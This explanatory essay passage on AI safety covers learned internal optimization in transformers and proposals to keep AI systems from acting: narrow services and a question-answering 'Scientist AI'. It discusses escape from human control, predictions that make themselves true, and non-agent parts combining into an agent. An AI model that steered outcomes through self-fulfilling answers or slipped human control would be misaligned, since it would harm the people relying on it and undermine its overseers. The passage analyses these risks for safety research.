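In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers to continue sequences generated by a hidden linear rule. They found evidence that the networks learned to set up a small optimization problem from the sequence and solve it internally. Probes could read an intermediate result of this calculation from the activations, and their accuracy improved from layer to layer. The researchers then designed the mesa-layer, which solves this kind of problem directly.

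Take the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, and suppose the rule is to multiply by some number w. The best w makes the squared errors as small as possible:

(w × 1 − 2)² + (w × 2 − 4)² + (w × 4 − 8)²

Gradient descent from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.01 gets to 0.84 after one step, and would predict 6.72 as the next number. The least-squares formula gives the best value at once:

w = (1×2 + 2×4 + 4×8) / (1² + 2² + 4²) = 42/21 = 2

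so the prediction is 16. An ordinary attention layer can take one step of gradient descent, whereas the mesa-layer finds the full solution, for many numbers at a time. In simple sequence tasks, a single mesa-layer did better than transformers with several ordinary layers, and it was easier to interpret.

This is optimization in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, since the network searches for the value that scores best on an internal criterion. But the criterion measures only how well a rule fits the sequence, and the network doesn't choose actions to bring about an outcome. A layer that fits rules to data also wouldn't replace the kind of search the Sokoban agent uses, so a network with a mesa-layer might still learn to plan.

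Supplying the right kind of search may not stop a network from learning its own, either. Leela Chess Zero comes with a conventional search through possible moves, but its network learned to look ahead anyway. Jenner and colleagues had no version trained without that search for comparison, so the network might have learned more look-ahead without it.

A built-in search also needs a goal. If a designer gives the maze agent a perfect route-finder, training still has to supply the destination, and it could supply "something red" as easily as "a door". If it supplied "something red", the agent would reach the wrong objects more efficiently. The designer could write the goal by hand, but for most useful tasks nobody knows how to write one that is accurate enough. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* is about how networks make predictions, and its results don't show whether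 a mesa-layer makes other learned optimizers less likely.

### Separate services and systems that don't act

Developers could also restrict the jobs they give AI systems. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a world in which advanced AI consists of many services, each with a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a component. Together they could do as much as a general agent, without any one of them needing broad goals. Michaud and colleagues cite Drexler for the related point that acting independently in the world takes many different skills, so a collection of narrow tools may be less likely to escape human control.

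In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose Scientist AI, a single powerful system that explains and predicts but doesn't act. Among other uses, they want it to help researchers build more capable AI systems safely, a job they consider particularly dangerous to give to an agent.

A system that only answers questions can still influence the world through its answers. If it predicts that a bank will fail, customers who read the prediction may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Training that rewarded the system for being correct in such cases could favour predictions that make themselves true. Bengio and colleagues would therefore keep the training objective independent of interactions with the real world, or ask only counterfactual questions, such as what would happen to the bank if nobody saw the answer.

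One objection to both proposals is that general agents will do better. Michaud and colleagues observe that the best AI systems in any field today are general ones, and their experiment with strings of digits suggests one reason broad training may help. Keeping people in charge of each action also takes time. If a person needs five minutes to approve each of a project's 100 steps, approval alone takes more than eight hours. A company whose competitors use agents may not accept that delay. The objection is weaker where people need a judgement more than an action. For example, a system that only estimates whether an agent's next action would cause harm could be useful even to companies that use agents.

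Another objection is that parts which aren't agents can form one. For example, one service might propose 1,000 plans, a second might predict the result of each, and a short program might carry out the plan with the best predicted result. Together they search through options and pick one by a criterion, although no part does both alone. The developers can read and change the criterion because it is in the short program. But picking the best of 1,000 predictions favours plans that the second service has wrongly judged to be good, so a mistake that would have done little harm in any single answer can determine which plan is carried out.

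Restricting what a system does also doesn't determine what it represents. A system that predicts people has to model their goals. Kobayashi and colleagues turned networks that predicted agents into networks that pursued the agents' destinations by adding only small controllers. Scientist AI would have to predict people too, so a test of the proposal should include measuring how little it would take to turn its predictions into actions.
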